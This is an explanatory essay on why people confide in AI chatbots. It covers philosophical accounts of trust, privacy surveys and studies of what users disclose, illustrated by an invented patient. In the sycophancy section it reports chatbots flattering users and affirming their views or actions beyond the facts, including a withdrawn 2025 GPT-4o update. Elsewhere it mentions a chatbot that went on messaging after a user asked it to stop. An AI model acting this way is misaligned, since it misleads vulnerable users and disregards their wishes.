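# Why people confide in AI chatbots, and when their trust is warranted

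## What do trust, reliance and disclosure mean when the listener is a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose assistants, so people can use the same program to draft a letter, look up a symptom or talk through a quarrel. Other firms sell companion chatbots, such as Replika, as friends or partners. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a statistical system that learns from very large amounts of text which words are likely to follow which. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) normally trains the model further on ratings in which people mark some answers as better than others. This can make its answers more pleasing as well as more informative. What a user types normally goes to the provider's servers, which send back a reply and keep a record of both.

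An invented case shows what confiding in a chatbot involves. Ruth has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis. She has not told her husband, because they have barely spoken since a fight over money he lent his brother. Late one evening she types all this into a general-purpose assistant and asks whether to tell him now or wait until she is calmer. The assistant says her anger is understandable and suggests waiting. She waits, and three nights later she reopens the conversation.

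Ruth disclosed something, she believed the answer well enough to act on it, and she came back. People can do any of these without the others. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users, one of whom said that people who are venting often don't want advice. Such a person discloses but has no answer to believe. Earlier support can also lead people to come back. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, describes a man who talked several times with a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, and then turned to it for further guidance.

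*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, found that the more participants trusted the system to do its task well, the more willing they said they were to give it personal information (coefficients of 0.36 to 0.57, where zero would mean no association). With simple texts, however, differences in the translation changed what participants thought of its quality and of the system, but not their willingness to disclose. Judging an output and entrusting information to the system are therefore related but separate decisions. Participants only stated their willingness and did not actually confide anything to the system.

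### Trust and mere reliance

In everyday speech, people would use the word "trust" for all of Ruth's acts. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give a narrower definition, widely used, in the management research paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

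In their model, that expectation depends on how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so Ruth might reasonably trust a chatbot about the symptoms of multiple sclerosis but not about her marriage. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable, which the truster judges partly by whether the other party's actions match its words. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which matters most when they know little about the other party.

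A person can have some of these qualities without the others, as Mayer and colleagues show with an example about confiding. An employee might not admit a mistake to a possible mentor who is highly skilled and known to be honest. If the mentor has no particular attachment to the employee, they may use the admission to benefit the company at the employee's expense. Good will alone is not enough either, since a kind but inept mentor could wreck the employee's career by telling the wrong colleague.

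The model also distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it. People may act as if they trusted when they do not, for instance because they see no risk or have no alternative. Ruth typed her diagnosis into a chatbot late in the evening, but this is poor evidence that she trusted it, since she may have done so because nobody else was awake.

The 1995 definition of trust is hard to apply to chatbots because Mayer and colleagues limit it to a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition. Some users do see a chatbot that way. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) warns that they may believe it "knows" or "cares" when it is generating statistically plausible text. But almost all of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and they still valued it. For them, "benevolence" can hardly mean what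 it means between an employee and a mentor. At most, it means that they expect the chatbot's answers to serve their interests.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people, which means counting on their good will, from merely relying on them, which means counting on their habits, fears or self-interest. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. Baier notes that after a poisoning, shoppers may keep buying from the same local shop because they have no choice. Similarly, people rely on a chatbot when they act on what it says or return to it for support, whether or not they trust it.

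Whether anyone can trust a machine in Baier's sense is disputed, because people disagree about whether the trusted party must have a will. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her view therefore allows for trust in a chatbot if it counts as an agent. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, treat trusting as one way of regarding something as a person, toward whom we could feel gratitude or a sense of betrayal. They take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, is warier. He objects to attaching human moral activities to AI, and his example is a European Commission expert group that wanted people to establish a relationship of trust with AI.

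Others think good will is the wrong test of trust even between people. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* reports Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Nguyen proposes that one form of trust is to stop asking whether a thing will do its job. Climbers trust a rope in this way and can feel betrayed when it fails. Sanford Goldberg answers that the anger in such cases is really aimed at the manufacturer. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether this rope will hold, whatever its maker intended, and that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their products work inside.

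Nguyen's version describes Ruth's situation best. The danger is that she stops checking, which she can do without believing that the program cares about her. Baier's version still applies to the company that runs the chatbot. Jones counts firms among the things that have wills, so even on a strict view of trust, Ruth can trust or distrust the company.

### The chatbot and the company behind it

Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. When she confides her troubles to a friend, for example, she trusts the friend to listen with some sympathy and keep the matter private, and usually not to step in and solve it. The friend both listens and keeps the confidence, but when Ruth confides in a chatbot, the program supplies the sympathetic reply while the provider holds the record.

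She therefore has two things to trust. Trusting the chatbot means expecting its answers to be competent, honest and in her interest. Trusting the provider means expecting the company to keep what she typed confidential and not use it against her. She could have good grounds for either kind of trust without the other. For example, a company with excellent security may run a chatbot that gives bad advice about marriages.

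*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) argues that the conversation only looks like an exchange between two parties. The provider decides how the chatbot responds, can change that at any time, and can end the conversation. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from Replika, and users who returned to companions they had had for many months described them as "cold" and "distant". They could not have prevented this from within the conversation. Because the provider shapes the answers as well as storing the records, both kinds of trust depend on the same company, but one requires good answers and the other requires discretion.

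Users do distinguish between the chatbot and the company behind it. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found that users of companion chatbots often trusted the AI as they would someone close, while feeling sceptical of the platform or resigned to it. People can also distrust a provider without doubting its competence. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) accepted that a chatbot might be secure, "as they say", but still felt it was wrong to give a large corporation personal information. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this student accepts the company's ability but doubts its benevolence. Such doubt appears to be common. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* reports that 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies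 to protect their data, while 39% did not trust them at all. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the result.

Sometimes, however, one kind of trust leads to the other. One man Cao and colleagues interviewed found the chatbot Flourish empathic and supposed that its makers would treat security as a high priority, but he assumed that his ChatGPT conversations might not be private. He inferred how the company would handle data from the product's purpose. A caring purpose may make careful handling more likely, but it is no evidence of how long the company keeps a conversation or who can open it.

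### Disclosure and privacy

Self-disclosure is telling another party something about oneself. It has breadth, the number of topics it covers, and depth, how intimate they are. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals, holidays and a commute discloses broadly but not very deeply. Ruth touched on only a few topics, but what she disclosed about each was sensitive, meaning its exposure could harm or shame her. Disclosure between people also tends to be reciprocal, with one person's admission prompting another's. This can happen with chatbots too. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which participants disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. The exchange is still unequal, because Ruth could be harmed if her diagnosis got out, while a chatbot risks nothing by saying it had a hard day.

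The standard explanation for why people confide in a chatbot when they doubt the company behind it is the privacy calculus. People weigh the benefit they expect from disclosing against the risk, and disclose when the benefit looks larger. On this account, Ruth doesn't need to trust the provider as long as she wants an answer more than she fears a leak. A June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use Chatbots for Health* fits this account. Among Americans who use chatbots for health, 29% said they would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not very or not at all comfortable.

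People don't trade their privacy for just any benefit, though. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users whether they would give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. On average they were unwilling, although nearly half of them already discussed their health with ChatGPT. One possible explanation is that people have to describe a symptom to get an answer about it, but they don't have to hand over their inbox. The theory also assumes that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks. Two participants in the study by Cao and colleagues doubted this. One said that an empathetic chatbot makes you drop your guard "without even knowing it", and another blamed impulsiveness, especially when speaking aloud. Even a careful user has to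 weigh a benefit that arrives within seconds against an uncertain harm that may come years later.

The privacy calculus is a theory of what people do. Contextual integrity, a framework that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, concerns whether a flow of information is proper, and its answer is that information should move by the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. Tran and colleagues set out its five parameters, which Ruth's case fills in as follows:

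| Parameter | When Ruth tells her neurologist | When Ruth tells the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Diagnosis and symptoms | Diagnosis, the quarrel, a family loan |
| Whom it is about | Ruth | Ruth, her husband and his brother |
| Sender | Ruth | Ruth |
| Recipient | A doctor | A technology company |
| Rule governing the flow | Medical confidentiality | The provider's terms and general law |

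The right-hand column includes two men who agreed to nothing, and weighing only what Ruth herself stands to gain or lose would overlook them. There is also no settled custom about what a chatbot may repeat, whereas everyone knows roughly what a doctor may repeat. A general-purpose chatbot can act as reference book, counsellor and friend within one conversation, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that such a vague social role leaves it unclear which norms of honesty apply. The same vagueness makes it unclear what the chatbot should keep confidential.

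Tran and colleagues tested the framework by asking each respondent to judge 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations, with seven details varied at random. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing identifying details made the sharing seem more appropriate. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company had no detectable effect, and neither did the purpose, the content or the country. This does not fit easily with contextual integrity, under which the recipient should matter a good deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of these conversations, whoever receives them, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions that users care about.

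### Agreement beyond the facts

Even if Ruth's words stay private, the chatbot's answer can fail her through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, praising them or validating them more than the facts warrant. Suppose Ruth writes that multiple sclerosis always ends in a wheelchair. The chatbot correctly replies that many people with the disease never need one, but when she insists, it tells her she is right. This is sycophancy about a fact, so asking a neurologist or checking a textbook could expose it.

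Social sycophancy is the unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. Suppose Ruth mentions that she has been secretly reading her husband's messages and asks whether that was so bad. The chatbot, having heard only her side, answers that she was only protecting herself. Ruth can't check that answer in a textbook, and her husband, who is best placed to object, is not in the conversation. One woman whom Cao and colleagues interviewed liked a chatbot to agree with her when she was venting, but if it took her side about her husband, she said, "I don't know that would be good."

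Cao and colleagues themselves describe sycophancy as persistent agreement that serves to keep users engaged. The broader definition doesn't specify a cause, which is useful because a model can become too agreeable without anyone planning it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and its answers became markedly more flattering. OpenAI admitted that the new version had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" in ways the company had not intended, and withdrew the update within days.

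## What do people tell chatbots, and do they trust them first?

Ruth is invented, so she can't show how often people confide in chatbots or what they say. To find out, researchers can either read people's chats or ask people about them.

### What the conversations give away

The most direct evidence comes from public collections of real chatbot conversations, such as WildChat and ShareGPT. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) is an early analysis of such conversations. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, it found that users often discussed sensitive topics and gave away email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations. Some people had typed in their social security numbers, which led to ShareGPT being withdrawn.

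These collections contain only conversations that users shared or allowed someone to record, and people who expect strangers to read their words probably hold some things back. Researchers also can't tell from a log why someone typed something or whether it was true. They rarely know who the user was, so they usually can't check how much a reader could correctly infer about that person from hints.

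Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, avoided this last problem by simulating both sides of the conversation. They drew 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large American government survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious psychological distress. One language model, Claude, played each person in a text chat about a difficult period. They told it to write casually, treat personal information as private by default and stay vague about anything that felt too sensitive. A second model, GPT-5.4, played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The simulated users averaged about 12 messages per conversation. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, with up to three guesses at each.

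On average, it found evidence about 9 of the 21 facts in each conversation. Its first guess was right for about 7 facts, and one of its three guesses was right for between 8 and 9. In the worst case, a single conversation revealed 15 facts about the user. She was a married mother of 43 with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital, had depression and an anxiety disorder, and had received counselling in the past year but was no longer receiving it. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than shorter ones, and the most distressed users revealed no more than the least distressed.

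To see whether the simulations were realistic, Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. The totals were almost identical, at 9.0 facts per simulated conversation and 9.1 per counselling session, but the kinds of fact were not:

| Fact about the person | Simulated chats with evidence of it | Simulated chats where the first guess was right | Counselling sessions with evidence of it |
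|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions, past or present | 98% | 93% | 58% |
| Severity of distress | 96% | 62% | 48% |
| Whether now in counselling | 94% | 84% | 88% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 63% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 41% | 88% |
| Occupation | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| Marital status | 45% | 42% | 56% |
| Education | 28% | 16% | 60% |
| Sex | 25% | 25% | 86% |
| Sexual orientation | 18% | 17% | 32% |
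| Income relative to the poverty line | 3% | 1% | 10% |

Claude's prompt placed it in a mental health chat and gave it a distress score, which helps explain why mental health facts came up so often. Real clients more often reveal their age or sex without meaning to, for instance by mentioning their family role. Wang and colleagues accept that their method probably overstates how much users reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about their demographic details.

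The study's most striking figures should be discounted further, because they count a fact as exposed if any of GPT-5.4's three guesses was right. By that measure, the model correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental health facts in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%. Severity of distress, one of the six, has only three possible values, so three different guesses are bound to include the right one. Two more of the six are yes-or-no questions about counselling. The first-guess column in the table is therefore a better guide.

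The simulations and counselling sessions don't show what real people tell chatbots, but the study is better evidence of how much someone with access to such a conversation could learn from it. Removing names and addresses would not prevent this, because a remark about a night shift or a school run can reveal details of someone's job or family.

### What people say they confide

Surveys can include people whose conversations researchers never read. Tran and colleagues asked their 300 American ChatGPT users which topics they often discussed with it. Work and academic subjects were the most common, at 53% each, but many people also discussed sensitive matters: 47% health or wellness, 35% personal finances, 27% mental health, 21% personal relationships and 13% legal questions. Only 6% reported sexual or erotic conversations, and Tran and colleagues note that their respondents reported much less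 sexual roleplay than studies of actual chat data have found. The samples differ, but some respondents may also have left out topics that embarrassed them.

Surveys of whole populations give lower figures. The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 10% of American adults, and 20% of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI as a secret confidant*). Only 49% of adults used chatbots at all, so about one chatbot user in five sought such support or advice. That is not far from the 27% of Tran and colleagues' respondents who discussed their mental health.

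Young people seem to turn to chatbots for personal matters more than older people do. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Both figures measure use rather than disclosure, since the advice may be about a breakup or a laptop problem, and a companion may be mainly a game. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the Gallup researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness drives people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

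Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, and more than a third said they had an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of this group could open up to their AI companion more easily than to some friends or family members. About one in three American teenagers who use AI companions have chosen to discuss something important or serious with AI instead of a real person, according to figures from the children's charity Common Sense Media that CHC reproduces.

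DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), which covers nearly 2,000 American adults, is the survey that comes closest to measuring secrets. Of those who used AI, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among parents with children at home, 43% said they had told a chatbot something they had never told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child, compared with 25% of users without children at home.

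DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, including its own AI chat service, so it benefits if people believe that users are telling secrets to careless companies. The question also seems easy to answer yes to. Read literally, it counts someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and tells their spouse but not their colleagues, because they have withheld it from someone on the list. The 32% therefore includes an unknown number of people who just had no reason to tell everyone.

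Surveys like these show how widely people disclose personal information much better than how much they reveal. A person who ticks "health" may have asked about sunburn or described a suicide attempt. Chat logs show that detail, but only for the people whose conversations they include. The two kinds of evidence can't be added together because they cover different people. Still, both support the conclusion that a large minority of chatbot users tell chatbots things that could harm or shame them if other people found out.

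### What people believe about privacy

Many of these people doubt that what they say will stay private. In a survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages or phone calls. They also rated how strongly they agreed that their chats would stay private, and the average was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), somewhat below the midpoint.

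Researchers call this mismatch between concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. Averages alone don't prove it, because the people who discussed their health might be the ones who expected privacy. But 47% of the sample discussed their health, and if answers to the privacy question followed a bell curve (the standard deviation was 27.6), only a little over a third of respondents were above the midpoint. So some people probably discussed their health even though they doubted that their chats were private or had no view either way. The averages don't show whether these people said less than the others.

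An American survey presented in February 2026 found less trust. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 chatbot users how far they agreed that chatbots handled their personal data securely and responsibly. The average answer was 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 61% felt uncomfortable or very uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chatbot, and 70% said they hesitated to share medical information. The researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, so their respondents were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

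UK respondents seemed much more willing to share health information. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues asked 211 people in the UK how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of information. Only 21% were "not at all willing" to share their health and medical history. The question may partly explain the difference. People in a pilot struggled to rate their willingness because they couldn't imagine why a chatbot would need the information, so Malki and colleagues told respondents to assume it was relevant to their task. Gumusel and colleagues described no task. The two surveys also differ in country, sample and answer format, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is what we would expect if people object to sharing medical details in the abstract and share them once they want an answer.

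The British figures also show that people generally guard information a thief could use more closely than details about their relationships or sexual orientation. The proportion wholly unwilling to share was 93% for banking details, 70% for personal photos, 66% for contact details such as full names and email addresses, 33% for personal life and relationships, and 14% for sexual orientation.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, heard similar reasoning when they interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. One man felt reassured because the chatbot didn't have his financial information. Another had told a chatbot about his weight because he didn't want to burden his wife. He thought a hacker would be disappointed by his data, since "my life is nothing special". Kwesi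 and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" to describe how people undervalue emotional disclosures because the harm is harder to picture than an emptied bank account.

Some users confide in chatbots because they misunderstand the law. Seven of the 21 believed that rules such as HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, protected what they told the chatbot. HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. One woman's therapists had always given her a confidentiality agreement to sign, and she assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something equivalent. Thirteen of the 21 never read privacy policies. In DuckDuckGo's much larger survey, only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats.

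People also misunderstand the privacy controls. Malki and colleagues showed respondents a setting that stops a company from using someone's chats to train its models, and 36% thought that switching it on would also remove what the model had already learned from those chats. Similarly, 43% expected that deleting all their chats would remove the learned patterns from the model immediately or within days. Deletion was the most common precaution these users took, but it doesn't undo training that has already happened.

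These mistakes account for part of the privacy paradox. Someone who thinks a chatbot is bound by medical confidentiality isn't acting against their own concerns when they describe their depression to it, because they trust the provider, though for a bad reason. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Only 29% of the British respondents had known that they could opt out of training, and about three-quarters of those who knew had not done so. Training worried them less than any other practice in the survey. Three-quarters were slightly concerned about it or not concerned at all, whereas more than half were quite or very concerned about companies selling conclusions about their health to advertisers. Many people who say they care about privacy may not care whether their chats are used for training.

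### Does trust come first?

People usually seem to need to trust someone before they confide in them. Few would tell a colleague about their depression if they expected the boss to find out. If the same were true of chatbots, people would have to trust one before confiding in it.

People don't always trust a chatbot before they confide in it. One person Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said, "I don't trust AI at all", and feared that hackers would get her sensitive information, yet she regularly used ChatGPT for mental health support. Mayer and colleagues' model allows for such cases because it separates the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. It is harder to say how often people confide because they trust the chatbot and how often they have another reason. Trust and disclosure could be connected in at least four ways, each with some evidence to support it.

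Trust may lead people to disclose. A woman whose therapists had "brought their own baggage" into sessions found a chatbot more neutral, which made her more willing to share things with it. A man who took no precautions assumed that any data about his mental health "could only be used for good". In the translation study described earlier, trust in the system correlated with willingness to give it personal information, which also fits this account.

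Disclosure may also create trust. Someone who types a worry, gets a kind and useful reply, and sees no harm come of it may conclude that confiding is safe. That conclusion would be weak, since a leak or misuse of the record might come to light only years later, or never. But it would produce the same correlation, because people who had already confided would report more trust. A one-time survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. One result from Gumusel and colleagues is mild evidence against the second. If confiding steadily built trust, long-standing users should be the most comfortable sharing personal information, but those with more than three years' experience were less comfortable. They may have been warier from the start, though. A proper test would follow the same people over time and check whether their trust rose after they confided.

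Need can lead people to confide in a chatbot without trusting the company behind it. About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said that professional help cost too much or was otherwise out of reach. One was a transgender woman in a remote rural area who had no friends at the time, few therapists nearby and a family who didn't really understand what she was going through. Another was a student with a part-time job who wanted a counsellor but couldn't afford one. She knew that AI might do something harmful in the future, but she asked herself, "How can I help myself right now?"

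Convenience can do the same when the stakes are lower. Some of Malki and colleagues' respondents tried to keep personal details out of their prompts but found the answers useless. One complained that "the responses I get back are too generic". This fits the privacy calculus because leaving out the details reduced both the risk and the benefit.

Finally, people may feel that caution is pointless. Five of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees took no precautions because they thought none would work. One of them assumed that whoever ran ChatGPT was probably selling what she said about her mental health, and added, "It's just the way all information goes, really." A British respondent felt that even avoiding the app wouldn't protect people, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point".

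Resignation doesn't fully explain why people confide in chatbots, because a person who has given up on privacy still needs a reason to tell one about a divorce. Most people also haven't given up on privacy entirely. When Tran and colleagues offered more personalised answers in return for access to email, average willingness was only 17 out of 100. Distrust can even make people more careful, as it did for some of the cynics in the British survey, one of whom wrote that "We are our own first line of defence".

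The same person can fit several of these accounts. Eleven of the 21 interviewees took no steps to protect their privacy, and some gave more than one reason. Of the 11, seven saw a possible harm but put immediate relief first, five were resigned, and five hoped their troubles would help improve AI for other people. None of the four accounts includes this last motive.

The other ten interviewees took precautions, which suggests that distrust affects how people confide as well as whether they do. One woman of 65 or over asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. Others left out names and dates. They said they were far more comfortable disclosing emotions this way. People who believe that nobody can connect a story with them have less need to trust the company that stores it. Wang and colleagues' results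 suggest that this comfort is partly mistaken, since a reader may be able to infer a lot about someone who never gives a name.

### Trust in the chatbot or in the company?

To show that trust causes disclosure, researchers would have to change people's trust and then record what they typed. They could, for example, give a random half of users a convincing promise of confidentiality and compare how much the two halves revealed about themselves. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot and how willing they would be to confide in it is a weaker test, because it doesn't show whether the trust or the willingness came first, and people may not do what they say they would. Malki and colleagues note that earlier research on chatbots has often found a difference between intended and actual disclosure.

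Tran and colleagues' experiment with 30 short scenarios falls in between. They varied the privacy safeguards at random, so differences in the answers can be attributed to the safeguards. But they measured how appropriate people found it for ChatGPT conversations to reach somebody else, not how much people then disclosed, so the experiment can't show whether a promise of confidentiality would change what people type. The effects were also small. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings fell by about 4 points when the user had not been told about the data collection, by 2 when identifying details stayed in, and by 1 when the conversations were not anonymous. Even with consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details all in place, the expected rating was about 41, still below the neutral point of 50.

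Other experiments change the chatbot instead of the company's promises. In the ones mentioned earlier, for example, participants disclosed more when the chatbot talked about its own feelings. If both groups believe the same company or research team is behind the chatbot, greater trust in the provider can't easily explain the difference. But the experiments don't show that trust in the chatbot explains it either. Participants may have shared something personal because the chatbot had, as people do in ordinary conversation.

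On current evidence, trust in the chatbot seems to predict disclosure better than trust in the provider does. Distrust of providers is widespread among people who discuss their health, money and relationships with chatbots, so most of this disclosure can't depend on trust in the provider. When Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees explained why they opened up, they often talked about the chatbot itself, saying it was neutral, was always available and wouldn't judge them. Their reasons for holding back tended to involve employers, insurers, hackers and what companies do with data.

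This finding is tentative because it rests largely on 21 interviews and on comparisons between group averages. None of these surveys or interviews measured both kinds of trust and compared them with what the same people typed. Trust in the provider may also matter more than the averages suggest, because it could determine which details people leave out. For example, Ruth might describe her marriage to a chatbot whose company she distrusts but leave out her husband's name.

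Kwesi and colleagues interviewed a man who preferred a chatbot to a therapist but never came to trust the company that ran the chatbot. He trusted the chatbot more with what he had to say because, he complained, therapists "hold stuff hostage" so that patients have to pay for another appointment. He was resigned to the company collecting his data, saying "I can't stop it anyway".

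## Why can a machine be easier to confide in than a person?

Confiding in a person is risky even if that person keeps the secret. If Ruth told her sister, "I've been reading my husband's messages," her sister might think less of her, mention it in a later quarrel or treat the husband differently. Ruth faces none of this when she types the same thing into a chatbot. Several explanations of why people open up to machines build on this difference, while others have more to do with availability and price.

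### What a person risks, and a machine avoids

Users often mention the fear of being judged. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who turned to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. They interviewed everyone, and some participants also kept diaries for four weeks or joined focus groups. One participant, who felt judged by people even while knowing that those people weren't judging, said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot". A kinder friend wouldn't help someone like this, because any human listener would bring on the fear.

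People may also worry about the social consequences of confiding in someone. A friend who doesn't judge may still tire of hearing about the same divorce. One participant kept some troubles from friends and family because constant complaints leave people "fatigued". Another didn't want to burden loved ones, despite being sure they would never see it as a burden. Friends also have their own troubles and may expect to be listened to in return. At work, employees may fear that admitting to anxiety will hurt their chances of promotion. That could explain why employees preferred AI counsellors to human ones for disclosing stress or anxiety, a finding mentioned in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*.

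People who log in to a chatbot with an email address are not strictly anonymous, because what they say can be connected to who they are, but they may still feel anonymous. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, traces that feeling to having nobody else in the room and nobody evaluating the answer as the person gives it. The paper describes a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although they know that somebody will eventually open the envelope. This may help explain why people confide in chatbots while doubting that their chats are private, since someone who might read their words later is easier to ignore than someone reacting in front of them.

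People also have more control over a typed conversation than a spoken one. Ruth can rewrite a sentence three times, stop for an hour or close the window without offending anybody. But it can be hard to get a chatbot to stop. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants complained that every message ended with more questions. One told a chatbot to stop asking them, and it still sent another message, promising not to bother them any more.

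Constant availability and low cost make a chatbot the only listener some people can get, though they don't make a confession less embarrassing. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025. One of their participants couldn't afford $200 for therapy or the reduced rate offered by BetterHelp, an online therapy company. A chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Availability and cost explain why someone would talk to a chatbot instead of nobody, but not why someone with a patient friend nearby would choose the chatbot.

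The last explanation is the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is objective and has no agenda. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) summarises the wider theory that people use different shortcuts to judge a message's credibility depending on whether they think a human or an algorithm is behind it. The machine heuristic would explain why the woman in the previous section found a chatbot more neutral than her therapists. It differs from feeling safe from judgement, which people can also feel when writing in a diary, without expecting impartial advice from it. The assumption can be wrong, since companies train chatbots partly on ratings that reward pleasing answers.

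These explanations all sound plausible, and in daily life they usually operate together. To separate them, researchers have to change one part of the situation and keep the rest constant.

### From ELIZA to the virtual interviewer

The history of people confiding in chatbots usually begins with ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. ELIZA did this with simple rules for rearranging words, so a user who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" might be told "Your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She knew ELIZA was only a program, but she minded having Weizenbaum there.

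In 1996, Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler statistically combined the results of many experiments on computer questionnaires in a meta-analysis. As Gratch and colleagues report, people disclosed more on computers than by traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised things. Weisband and Kiesler suggested that computers gave people an illusion of privacy and a sense that nobody could criticise them. Perceived empathy can't explain the result, because people get no sympathy from an electronic form.

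Gratch and colleagues then tested whether believing that someone is listening is enough to make people more guarded. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who nodded, sympathised and asked about topics such as sleep. They told a randomly chosen group that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told the rest that a colleague in another room was controlling her and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a hidden operator controlled some of the interviews and software ran the others.

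Participants who believed a computer was running the interview reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person was (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also did less to present themselves in a good light (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or software actually ran the interview made no detectable difference to either score.

The first result is weaker than it looks. Gratch and colleagues report a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, but their own averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. They also analysed only 154 of the 239 people, leaving out, among others, those who answered wrongly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. And both scores come from questionnaires, so they don't show how much anyone revealed. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) summarises a 2014 journal article by Gale Lucas and colleagues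 that does provide such evidence: participants gave more personal details when they believed that nobody was operating the interviewer.

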